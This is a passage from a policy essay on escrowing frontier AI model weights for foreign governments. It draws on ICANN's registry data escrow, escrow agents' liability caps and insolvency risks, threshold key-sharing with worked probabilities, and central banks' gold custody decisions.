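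Release is just as quick. The agent must give ICANN everything it holds within 24 hours of written notice from ICANN that, for example, the registry has gone bankrupt or its agreement has ended. The registry gets no time to object. Eight days without a valid full deposit, counted from a Sunday, is also grounds for release.

A weight escrow could adopt that last rule. If a company did not deliver a new model within, say, 30 days of its launch, the custodian could release the previous one. The depositor's government could then no longer let the escrow go out of date unnoticed. A company would reasonably object to losing control of its weights because a courier was late, so the penalty might be that the custodian temporarily runs the model as a service instead of releasing a copy.

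ICANN's *Registry Data Escrow* lists eight approved agents. Three are in mainland China, one each is in Germany, the Netherlands, Russia and Taiwan, and the eighth is the business now called Escode. Organisations in Beijing and Taipei follow the same procedures, which supports the idea that escrow agents can stay out of politics. But each registry chooses its own agent, with ICANN's consent, so a Taiwanese registry never has to trust a Chinese agent.

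ICANN has also shown that a custodian can be replaced in an orderly way. It runs a similar scheme for registrars, the retailers that sell domain names. The scheme began in 2007 after a scandal at the registrar RegisterFly, according to Domain Incite's *DENIC kicks out NCC as ICANN’s sole escrow agent*. ICANN pays for one agent, and registrars that prefer another approved agent pay for it themselves. In July 2023 the German organisation DENIC replaced NCC Group, Escode's owner at the time, as the agent ICANN pays for. NCC Group kept serving its existing registrars until November 2024 (ICANN's *Registrar Data Escrow Program*), which gave them more than 15 months to move.

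### The failure of .wed

In December 2017, .wed, a domain for weddings, became the first commercial top-level domain to need ICANN's emergency service. Atgron, the small American company behind it, sold names for about $50 a year but charged $30,000 to renew them after two years. The domain had about 40 names left when Atgron's contract with the New Zealand company that ran its systems expired. Nominet, which runs the .uk domain, took over.

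ICANN announced that Atgron's public directory of name holders had failed. But *As .wed goes EBERO, did the first new gTLD just fail?* (Murphy, 2017) reports that, according to sources, someone had switched it off deliberately. ICANN's rules allowed an emergency takeover after 24 hours of downtime in a week, and losing the directory would do less harm than losing the domain names. ICANN knew in advance that the service would end and coordinated the handover, so it is unclear whether Nominet had to rely on the escrowed data or received what it needed directly.

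A mechanical rule evidently helps when everyone wants the rescue to succeed. Similarly, a company that disagreed with its government's order might help its customers meet the conditions for releasing the escrowed weights, though the government would probably treat that as evasion.

The emergency arrangement also lasted for years. ICANN ended Atgron's contract only in October 2020, and in May 2021 it was still planning to look for a successor, according to ICANN's *Next Steps for the .WED Generic Top-Level Domain* (2021). People with .wed names could not renew them in the meantime. IANA, which records who runs each top-level domain, lists the emergency programme as the holder of .wed. An AI model kept in such a programme for three years would be of little use.

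The system works largely because ICANN, the beneficiary, has the power to take a domain away from a registry that stops making deposits. Sweden has no such power over an American AI company, although the EU might gain some by requiring escrow in public contracts. Leaked registry data would also do far less harm than leaked weights, so ICANN can accept agents that protect the files with "commercially reasonable measures".

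### A billion-dollar model and a £2.5 million promise

An escrow contract can limit how much the agent has to pay if it breaks the contract. NCC Group's *Terms and Conditions for Escrow Services* (2018), which it was still offering to British public bodies in 2022, set the limit at £2.5 million except in cases such as fraud. That is about $3.4 million at the exchange rate in Paul, Weiss' *TDR Capital to Acquire Escode from NCC Group*. Escrow London limits its liability to one year's escrow fees, which may be much less.

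Suppose an agent on NCC Group's terms holds weights that cost $1 billion to train, and the agent's negligence allows a spy to steal them. The AI company can recover at most a third of one percent of the training cost. The terms exclude its lost profits and anything it owes to hospitals or banks attacked with the stolen model. The training cost is only a rough measure of the loss, since the company keeps the original weights, but a cyberattack could cause more than a billion dollars in damage.

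The cap also gives the agent little reason to spend money on security. Suppose spending $10 million a year would cut the yearly chance of theft from 5% to 1%. The company's expected losses would fall by $40 million a year, but the agent's would fall by only 4% of $3.4 million, or about $136,000. The agent will therefore not spend the money unless someone pays it to, and the contract should specify who will.

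A wrongful refusal could cost the agent even less. If the US government threatened Escode's American business, Escode would have to weigh a payment of at most $3.4 million against the risk to a company that sold for £275 million, or about $370 million. Its lawyers would probably advise it to refuse and pay. Removing the cap would help only to a limited extent, because a billion-dollar claim would bankrupt the agent and go mostly unpaid.

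The contract would therefore guarantee reasonable care and a small payment, but not that the beneficiary would get the model. The agent's reputation gives stronger protection, since all its customers pay for reliability and many could leave after a public failure. But most of them worry about a supplier going bankrupt, and might well forgive an agent for obeying the American government.

A beneficiary would do better with a right to specific performance, a court order that makes a party do what the contract requires. ICANN's *Base Registry Agreement* (2026) lets ICANN and the registry seek such an order, on the grounds that a breach could cause irreparable damage. For a weight escrow, the court would have to act within days, and the agent might still face a conflicting order from a court elsewhere.

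### Sale, resignation and insolvency

A private custodian may change owners soon after a state chooses it. NCC Group bought Iron Mountain's escrow business in 2021 and sold its escrow division, Escode, to the private equity firm TDR Capital five years later. A customer who signed with Iron Mountain in 2020 has therefore seen its custodian change owners twice without choosing either buyer. Private equity firms usually resell their companies after some years, and the next buyer could be American or have investments in AI companies.

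A sale can also weaken security. Escode used to belong to NCC Group, a cybersecurity company, and now belongs to an investment fund. According to NCC Group's *Completion of the sale of Escode* (2026), NCC Group will keep supplying IT support and other services for 12 months, with a possible six-month extension for IT. This may be safe, but a depositor of frontier weights would want to know which NCC Group staff could still access Escode's systems.

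An agent can also resign. Escrow London may end its contract for any reason with 60 days' notice. A government that wanted to stop a release could press the agent to resign before any dispute arose, and the agent could do so without breaching its contract. The beneficiary would have two months to find a replacement, and the depositor might reject the replacement.

If an agent goes bankrupt, its creditors should have no claim to the weights, because the depositor still owns them under Escrow London's template. But an insolvency administrator could dismiss the engineers, stop paying for the data centre and lock the building. NCC Group's general terms let the client terminate if the agent winds itself up, but that doesn't help someone who needs the model that week. An escrow contract for weights should require the agent to transfer the deposit to a named successor as soon as it becomes insolvent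 or changes hands, and to rehearse the transfer beforehand.

### Courts, customers and governments

Speed is a private agent's greatest advantage. NCC Group's terms gave clients 30 days to agree on a contract and another 30 to sign it, while the uranium bank in Kazakhstan took 13 years to set up. A private agent also has no foreign policy and no member states to satisfy, so it can serve Sweden and Chile on the same terms if both pay its fees.

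However, the agent must obey the courts and government of the country where it is based, and any foreign branch must obey those of its host country. A British agent with American staff would be exposed to the export-control orders described earlier. Britain could also be a beneficiary, and might want the agent to serve it first.

If an agent receives a court order for the data, ICANN requires it to warn ICANN and the registry, unless the law forbids this, and to give them time to challenge the order. The agent doesn't have to challenge the order itself. Escrow London protects itself further by reserving the right to hand the deposit to a court if anyone threatens to sue, and let the parties argue there. A court clerk's office is not secure enough to hold a model that foreign intelligence services want to steal.

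Commercial interests may also lead the agent to favour the depositor. In ICANN's scheme for registries, the depositor chooses the agent and pays its fees, although ICANN must approve the choice. Escrow London reserves the right to do other business with its clients as freely as if it were not their escrow agent. An AI company could be a valuable customer for such business, whereas a small state might buy only escrow. The beneficiaries should therefore jointly pay the agent, and the contract should forbid the agent from selling other services to the depositor.

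States would have little reason to accept a private agent's verdict on a disputed cutoff. The agent has no immunity and can't sign a treaty, and a foreign ministry would be unlikely to let a company in Manchester decide whether an American security order was genuine. ICANN's agents avoid this problem because they release the data when ICANN tells them to and make no judgments of their own. An agent could likewise store the weights while an international panel ruled on claims.

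### Four possible repairs

The depositor could license the weights to a purpose trust, a legal arrangement in which trustees hold property for a stated purpose instead of for particular people. Jersey allows such trusts if they have an enforcer, someone who can hold the trustees to the purpose. The trust would own the storage devices and hire the agent. If the agent went bankrupt or was sold to an unsuitable buyer, the trustees could hire another. But the trustees would have to obey the local courts, so a trust helps more against commercial risks than against political ones.

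Appointing the agent by treaty would reduce the political risks. The host state could promise not to seize the deposit or interfere with its release, as Kazakhstan did for the uranium that a Kazakh company stores for the IAEA. The agent would then be a contractor, and the states would handle any dispute among themselves. The agent could start work under an ordinary contract while the states negotiated the treaty.

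Insurance could cover losses that exceed the agent's liability. If the chance of theft is 1% a year, a policy that pays $1 billion would cost at least $10 million a year. But insurers commonly exclude war and some state-backed cyberattacks, and the most likely thieves work for states. A payment also can't replace the model for a state whose claim the agent has refused.

Setting aside money to run the model would be more useful. ICANN required applicants for new top-level domains to guarantee between $18,000 and $300,000 each, enough to pay an emergency operator for up to three years, according to Domain Incite's *ICANN tests emergency registry with dead dot-brand*. Six months of chips for the emergency AI service described earlier, with 50,000 simultaneous users, would cost about $28 million. The beneficiaries could put that sum in a bank account outside the depositor's country, though they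 would still have to find the chips.

The most promising fix is the split described earlier, in which the agent stores only the encrypted weights and others hold the key and release it under a standard such as the Weight Custody Manifest. Neither a new owner of the agent nor a court that seized the file could then read the weights, and the agent would do much the same work as it does now.

The liability cap would also fit the risk much better. If the agent lost an encrypted copy in normal times, the company could send another for far less than £2.5 million. During a cutoff, the company might be forbidden to send a replacement, so the beneficiaries should keep a second copy with an agent in another country. Unlike ICANN's agents, neither agent could open the file to test it, so someone with access to the key would have to run the model before the agents stored the file.

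## Dividing custody among several holders: lessons from gold reserves

An escrow with storage agents in two countries and separate key holders already divides custody, but people use "divided custody" to mean three different arrangements.

Several custodians can each keep a full copy of the weights, which each can read and release without the others. Sweden can then recover the weights as long as one custodian honours its claim, but carelessness by any one of them could let a thief steal the weights.

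The custodians can instead hold shares of one key, while storage agents in several countries or the beneficiary itself keep copies of the encrypted file.

The founders can also divide custody by function, with the charter and board in one country, the machines in another and the keys in a third. Gretzinger's plan partly does this, with a seat in Switzerland and machines in the EU. The model won't start unless all three parts work, so each of the three governments can stop a release.

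Some arrangements only look divided. If agents in three countries store the encrypted file but one person holds the key, that person can refuse a release or leak the key without the others' agreement. If one cloud company stores full copies in three of its data centres, the copies still have a single holder and probably the same administrators. A useful test is to count how many holders it would take to block a release, and how many a thief would have to rob or bribe to get the weights.

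### A calculation with three custodians

Suppose that each custodian has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing a valid claim and a 5% annual chance of leaking what it holds, and that these events are all independent.

If three custodians each hold a full copy, Sweden goes without the model only if all three refuse, a probability of 0.1³, or 0.1%. The weights leak if at least one custodian leaks them, a probability of 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%.

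If any two of three key shares can decrypt the weights, a release fails when at least two holders refuse. If each holder independently has a 10% chance of refusing, the probability of failure is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. A thief also needs two shares, so if the chance of stealing each one is 5%, the same formula gives about a 0.7% chance of theft.

When the custodians divide the functions, a release fails if any one of them refuses. The probability of this is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. A thief needs both the file from the machines' operator and the key from the key holder, and the probability of getting both is 0.05², or 0.25%.

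If there is also a 5% chance that a common pressure, such as a threat of sanctions, makes every custodian refuse at once, the chance of refusal for full copies becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1%.

| Arrangement | Wrongful refusal | Leak within a year | Wrongful refusal with common pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One custodian | 10% | 5% | 14.5% |
| Three full copies | 0.1% | 14.3% | 5.1% |
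| Two of three key shares | 2.8% | 0.7% | 7.7% |
| Three functions, all needed | 27.1% | 0.25% | 30.7% |

Key shares carry a lower risk of both leaks and refusal than a single custodian. Full copies almost triple the chance of a leak, so few depositors would accept them. Copies do make refusal very unlikely, but most of that advantage disappears under common pressure. Refusal is 28 times less likely with copies than with key shares if the holders face no common pressure, and only about a third less likely if they do.

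Dividing the functions protects well against theft but makes a release more likely to fail. The founders could put machines in two countries, either of which could run the model, and split the key among three holders, any two of whom could unlock the weights. That would cut the chance that refusals block a release from 27% to about 13%, not counting pressure that affects several holders at once. Most of the remaining risk would come from the single board.

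Adding more custodians of the same kind reduces the risk of refusal only a little; choosing dissimilar custodians reduces it more. With five key holders, any three of whom can decrypt, the chance of refusal under common pressure falls from 7.7% to 5.8%, and adding more holders cannot bring it below 5%. If the founders chose three holders so unlike each other that the chance of a common refusal was 1%, the total chance of refusal would be 3.8%.

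The same is true of leaks. If all three key holders keep their shares in the same model of tamper-resistant device, a 2% chance that someone finds a flaw in it raises the chance of a leak from 0.7% to 2.7%. Buying the devices from different manufacturers would avoid this.

These probabilities are made up, and they leave out how custodians influence one another. The first custodian to release a full copy would take all the blame, so each might wait for another to do it. Two key holders who act together share the blame, but either can use the other's hesitation as an excuse not to act. The calculation also treats a refusal and a leak as equally bad, although only the leak is permanent. A depositor might reasonably prefer a 10% chance of refusal to a 1% chance of a leak, while a beneficiary would prefer the opposite.

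### How central banks spread their gold

Central banks have had to decide how to spread a valuable asset among custodians for decades, and several have recently changed their minds.

In one of the largest moves, Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, decided in 2013 to store half its gold in Frankfurt by 2020, and it finished about three years early. The Bundesbank reports that it brought home 674 tonnes, 300 from New York and 374 from Paris. It moved only 37 tonnes in the first year but 216 in 2016. According to The Local's *Germany brings all its gold back from Paris to quell conspiracy theories* (2017), the operation cost about €7.7 million, which is roughly €11 per kilogram.

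The Bundesbank said it stores gold at home to build public confidence and in foreign trading centres so that it can quickly exchange the gold for foreign currency. Paris no longer served the second purpose because France and Germany both use the euro, so the Bundesbank removed all its gold from the city. It left 1,236 tonnes in New York and 432 in London.

In 2014 the Dutch central bank, DNB, moved 122.5 tonnes of gold from New York to Amsterdam, which cut the share of its gold held in the United States from 51% to 31%, according to Central Banking's *Netherlands Bank moves 122.5 tonnes of gold from New York to Amsterdam*. DNB wanted to distribute its gold more evenly and hoped to reassure the public, Fox News reported at the time. Between March and August 2026, citing "increasing geopolitical unrest", it moved another 86 tonnes from New York and Ottawa to London, where gold is easier to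 sell in a crisis. DNB now holds 32% of its gold in London, 31% in the Netherlands and 18.5% each in New York and Ottawa.

DNB (2026) used two methods for the second transfer. It sold about 59 tonnes in New York and bought the same amount in London. It also shipped more than 27 tonnes from North America to the Netherlands and sent a similar quantity of higher-quality bars from there to London. It used both methods partly to gain experience, in case a future crisis ruled one out. A weight custodian could likewise rehearse two ways of releasing a model, such as sending a key to the beneficiary and running the model itself.

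India has brought home more gold than the Netherlands and Poland combined. It moved 107 tonnes in the year to March 2024, 104 the next year and 168 the year after, according to Deccan Chronicle. Prokerala's *RBI brings back 60 tonnes of gold from overseas custodians* (2026) reports another 60 tonnes in the six months to September 2026, which brings the total to 439 tonnes in three and a half years. India now has 84% of its gold at home, up from less than half in March 2024. The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) publishes the tonnages in its *Half Yearly Report on Management of Foreign Exchange Reserves* (2026) but doesn't explain the moves there.

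Poland flew about 100 tonnes of gold from London to Warsaw on eight night flights in 2019, and the governor of its central bank presented the gold as a symbol of the country's strength. Poland has bought heavily since then and had 632 tonnes by the end of June 2026, according to the World Gold Council's *Central Banks*.

### The dispute over gold in New York

Germany's 1,236 tonnes of gold in New York became a political issue after Donald Trump returned to office. In spring 2025 the conservative politician Markus Ferber demanded that Bundesbank officials personally count the bars, and told Reuters that Trump might one day have "creative ideas" about foreign gold (Fortune, 2025). In January 2026 Emanuel Mönch, a former head of research at the Bundesbank, said storing so much gold in the United States seemed risky and advised the bank to consider bringing it home (Kitco News, 2026).

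Two months later the far-right party Alternative for Germany proposed in parliament bringing all the gold home. Müller (2026) reports in *Germany has world's second biggest gold reserve. Time to cash it in?* that the other parties were unimpressed. A Social Democrat argued that gold in New York gave Germany flexibility, and a Green said it was safe there. Parliament sent the motion to its finance committee. Ma (2026) reports in *Europe sent its gold to the U.S. for safe keeping* that Italian politicians have made similar demands, citing Trump's threats to seize Greenland.

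The Bundesbank still trusts the Federal Reserve, arguing that the United States would harm itself if it shook confidence in financial markets. President Macron made much the same argument about American AI in June 2026, when a cutoff had already happened despite that risk. The argument is stronger for gold than it would be for weights, because Washington believed it had a security reason to restrict Mythos 5, whereas German gold in a New York vault poses no security threat.

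Between July 2025 and January 2026, France sold the last 129 tonnes of gold it held in New York and bought the same amount in Europe. The Banque de France says the old bars did not meet modern purity standards, and that selling them was simpler than a long, risky transport operation. Its governor said the decision to keep the new bars in Paris was "not politically motivated", according to Kitco News (2026). That is plausible, since the bank had been replacing substandard bars since 2005, but upgrading them did not require France to move its gold out of New York.

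These moves reduce dependence on the United States less than they seem to. In *Gold reserve repatriations don’t mean central banks are de-dollarizing*, Hoffman (2026) quotes Federal Reserve economist Colin Weiss, who compared the gold moves with the central banks' foreign currency reserves. Germany still keeps more than 80% of those reserves in dollars, and France about 60%. Washington could freeze dollar assets much more easily than it could seize gold in Paris. The beneficiary of a weight escrow could likewise remain dependent on the United States if it spread its keys over five countries but ran the model on American chips.

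### The 2026 storage survey

The World Gold Council, an industry body, asks central banks each year where they store their gold. In its *Technical and operational considerations of gold reserves management* (2026), 57% named the Bank of England and 49% said they stored at least some gold at home. The figures add up to more than 100% because banks can name several places. Miningmx's *Central banks likely to increase gold reserves in next 12 months* gives the other main results.

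| Location | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | 64% | 57% |
| At home | 59% | 49% |
| Federal Reserve Bank of New York | 17% | 14% |
| Swiss National Bank | 12% | 6% |
| Declined to answer | 8% | 20% |

The fall in domestic storage is surprising while India and others are bringing gold home, but it probably comes mostly from the banks that declined to answer. Among those that did answer, the share with gold at home went from 64% to 61%, and the share using the Bank of England hardly changed. The share with gold in Switzerland still fell from 13% to about 8%. This is a small sign that Switzerland's appeal as a custodian may be weakening, although different banks may have answered each year.

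In the same survey, about 10% of the banks said they had spread their gold over more foreign locations in the past 12 months, up from 2% a year earlier, and 9% had increased storage at home, up from 5%. For the next 12 months, 9% planned to diversify abroad and 7% planned to store more at home. Evidently, not all central banks think home is always the best place to store gold.

### Why weights are different

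A central bank owns its gold and wants to keep it, so if it doubts a custodian, it can take the gold home, where a foreign government cannot freeze it. Venezuela brought home 160 tonnes in 2011 and 2012, according to Ma, but left some gold in London. From 2018 the Bank of England withheld about 31 tonnes that Nicolás Maduro's government wanted returned, and British courts spent years considering who could act for the Venezuelan central bank.

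Sweden can't take escrowed weights home the way it can gold, because once it has a readable copy, the custodian has released them. The closest equivalent is to store the encrypted file in Sweden and leave the key shares abroad. Nobody could then seize the file, but Sweden would still need the key holders' help to use it.

Dividing gold among vaults limits the loss from theft, but storing a full copy of the weights in each vault increases the risk. A bank that keeps a third of its gold in each of three vaults loses only a third if thieves empty one. If each vault has an independent 5% chance of being robbed, the chance of losing all the gold is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. With a full copy of the weights in each vault, a single robbery is enough to lose control of the whole model, and the chance of at least one robbery is 14.3%. Key shares are more like gold in this respect, since a thief who robs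 one vault gets nothing useful.

The French and Dutch sales in New York have no equivalent for weights either, because no market sells a second copy of Mythos 5.

Nearly all the moves described above also took place in calm conditions, with the old custodian's cooperation, so we can infer little from them about what the Federal Reserve would do if a president ordered it to keep an ally's gold. Changing custodians took the Dutch about six months and the Germans more than four years, so a central bank has to act well before it needs the gold. A beneficiary of a weight escrow would likewise have to settle the arrangements before a cutoff.

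### Choosing unlike custodians

Spreading assets over several countries doesn't help if those countries act together. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States and its allies froze about $300 billion of Russian reserves (Njiraini 2026, *Why European Central Banks Want Their Gold Back*). Russia had spread them over several currencies and countries, but nearly all the governments involved joined the sanctions within days. They could not reach the gold that Russia kept at home.

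Custodians differ politically if a threat that would make one refuse to release the weights would not work on the others. This depends partly on where they are, but custodians in three different countries may all rely on the same bank, and two in the same country may have little in common.

The depositor's government would probably prefer custodians that are alike. Forethought's proposed AGI project, in which six of nine founding countries could decrypt the weights, illustrates the problem. Forethought chose five English-speaking countries because they already share sensitive information, and four others because the chip industry depends on them. It left out China because it presumed the United States would refuse. This group would be fairly acceptable to the United States, but the other eight founders all work closely with it on security.

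The chip-producing countries are a better choice of custodian than they might seem, because they can retaliate against pressure. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But that leverage did not stop the Dutch government from restricting ASML's sales to China under American pressure.

Key shares make it easier to include custodians that the depositor doesn't fully trust. With full copies, the depositor has to trust every custodian. Suppose instead that decrypting the weights takes any three of five key shares, each with a different holder. If each holder has a 5% chance of leaking its share within a year, the chance that a thief obtains three is about 0.1%. If one of the five is certain to pass its share to a hostile state, the chance rises to 1.4%, which is still below the 5% for a single custodian. An American company might therefore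 accept one key holder in a country like Brazil or India, where it would never allow a full copy of the weights to be kept.

For an escrow between an American company and Sweden and Chile, the five holders might be a retired Swiss judge, the central bank of Japan, a private escrow agent in Britain, a university in Brazil and a small treaty agency in Vienna. The US government could threaten to sanction the judge personally, reduce its military support for Japan or cut the escrow agent off from its American customers. The university has few American interests to lose, though the Brazilian government has many. To block a release, the US government would have to succeed with three of the five, probably through several departments. It could still pressure all five at once by threatening to cut them off from the dollar, and only a custodian that did no business in dollars would escape that threat.

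American officials might object to Brazil as a holder, and Chilean officials might object if no holder were Spanish-speaking. To handle such objections, each side could be allowed to reject a few names from a longer list without giving reasons, as parties to an arbitration often do when choosing a panel.

Giving the depositor and the beneficiary a share each would change very little in a disputed cutoff, though it might seem fair. If the depositor always refused and the beneficiary always agreed, a release under a three-of-five rule would need two of the other three holders, just as it would if those three held all the shares under a two-of-three rule. The depositor's share would matter mainly when the depositor wanted to help, for example after a bankruptcy or a sabotage attack.

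### Replacing a key holder

Over ten or twenty years, some holders will die, resign or lose the trust of the others. A departing holder can promise to destroy its share, but nobody can check that it kept no copy. The remaining holders therefore need to make the old share useless.

The holders can replace their shares without changing the key. In the earlier example, the key was 7, and the line f(x) = 7 + 5x gave the three holders the shares 1, 6 and 0, modulo 11. The holders now choose a second line that equals zero at x = 0, say g(x) = 3x. Its values at 1, 2 and 3 are 3, 6 and 9. Adding these to the old shares, again modulo 11, gives the new shares 4, 1 and 9. Any two of the new shares still give the key 7, because the second line adds nothing at x = 0.

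Suppose the third holder leaves and keeps the old share, 0. A thief who draws a line through that share and the first holder's new share, 4, gets the wrong key, 6. In practice, each holder contributes a random line, so no one knows the total slope. The remaining holders can also compute a share for a newcomer without revealing their own shares or rebuilding the key. Cryptographers have known such methods since the 1990s.

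Renewing the shares regularly helps even if no holder leaves. With a 5% yearly chance of theft from each holder and no renewal, a thief has a 13% chance of collecting two of three shares within five years. If the holders renew their shares every year, the thief has to steal two in the same year, and the chance over five years falls to about 3.6%.

Renewal works only if the remaining holders destroy their old shares. If one of them secretly keeps an old share and later combines it with the departed holder's, the two can recover the key. The depositor can limit the damage by encrypting its next model with a new master key. The two could then open only older models, and only if they also had the encrypted files. A company under a cutoff order may not be able to help with a new master key, so in a crisis the holders would have to rely on renewal.

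Empty seats are a more serious danger than disloyal former holders. If any three of five holders can approve a release, it can go ahead even if two refuse. With two seats vacant, all three remaining holders must agree. If each holder independently has a 10% chance of refusing, the vacancies raise the chance of a blocked release from 0.9% to 27.1%. A government that wanted to weaken an escrow could delay appointments, as the United States did at the World Trade Organization.

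The founders should name at least two reserve holders in advance and give them training and equipment. If a seat stays empty for 30 days, the remaining holders should be able to give a new share to the first reserve holder without anyone else's approval. They can do this in an afternoon, whereas the Bundesbank took more than four years to move all its gold out of Paris. But at least three holders have to take part, so they must do this before three seats are empty.
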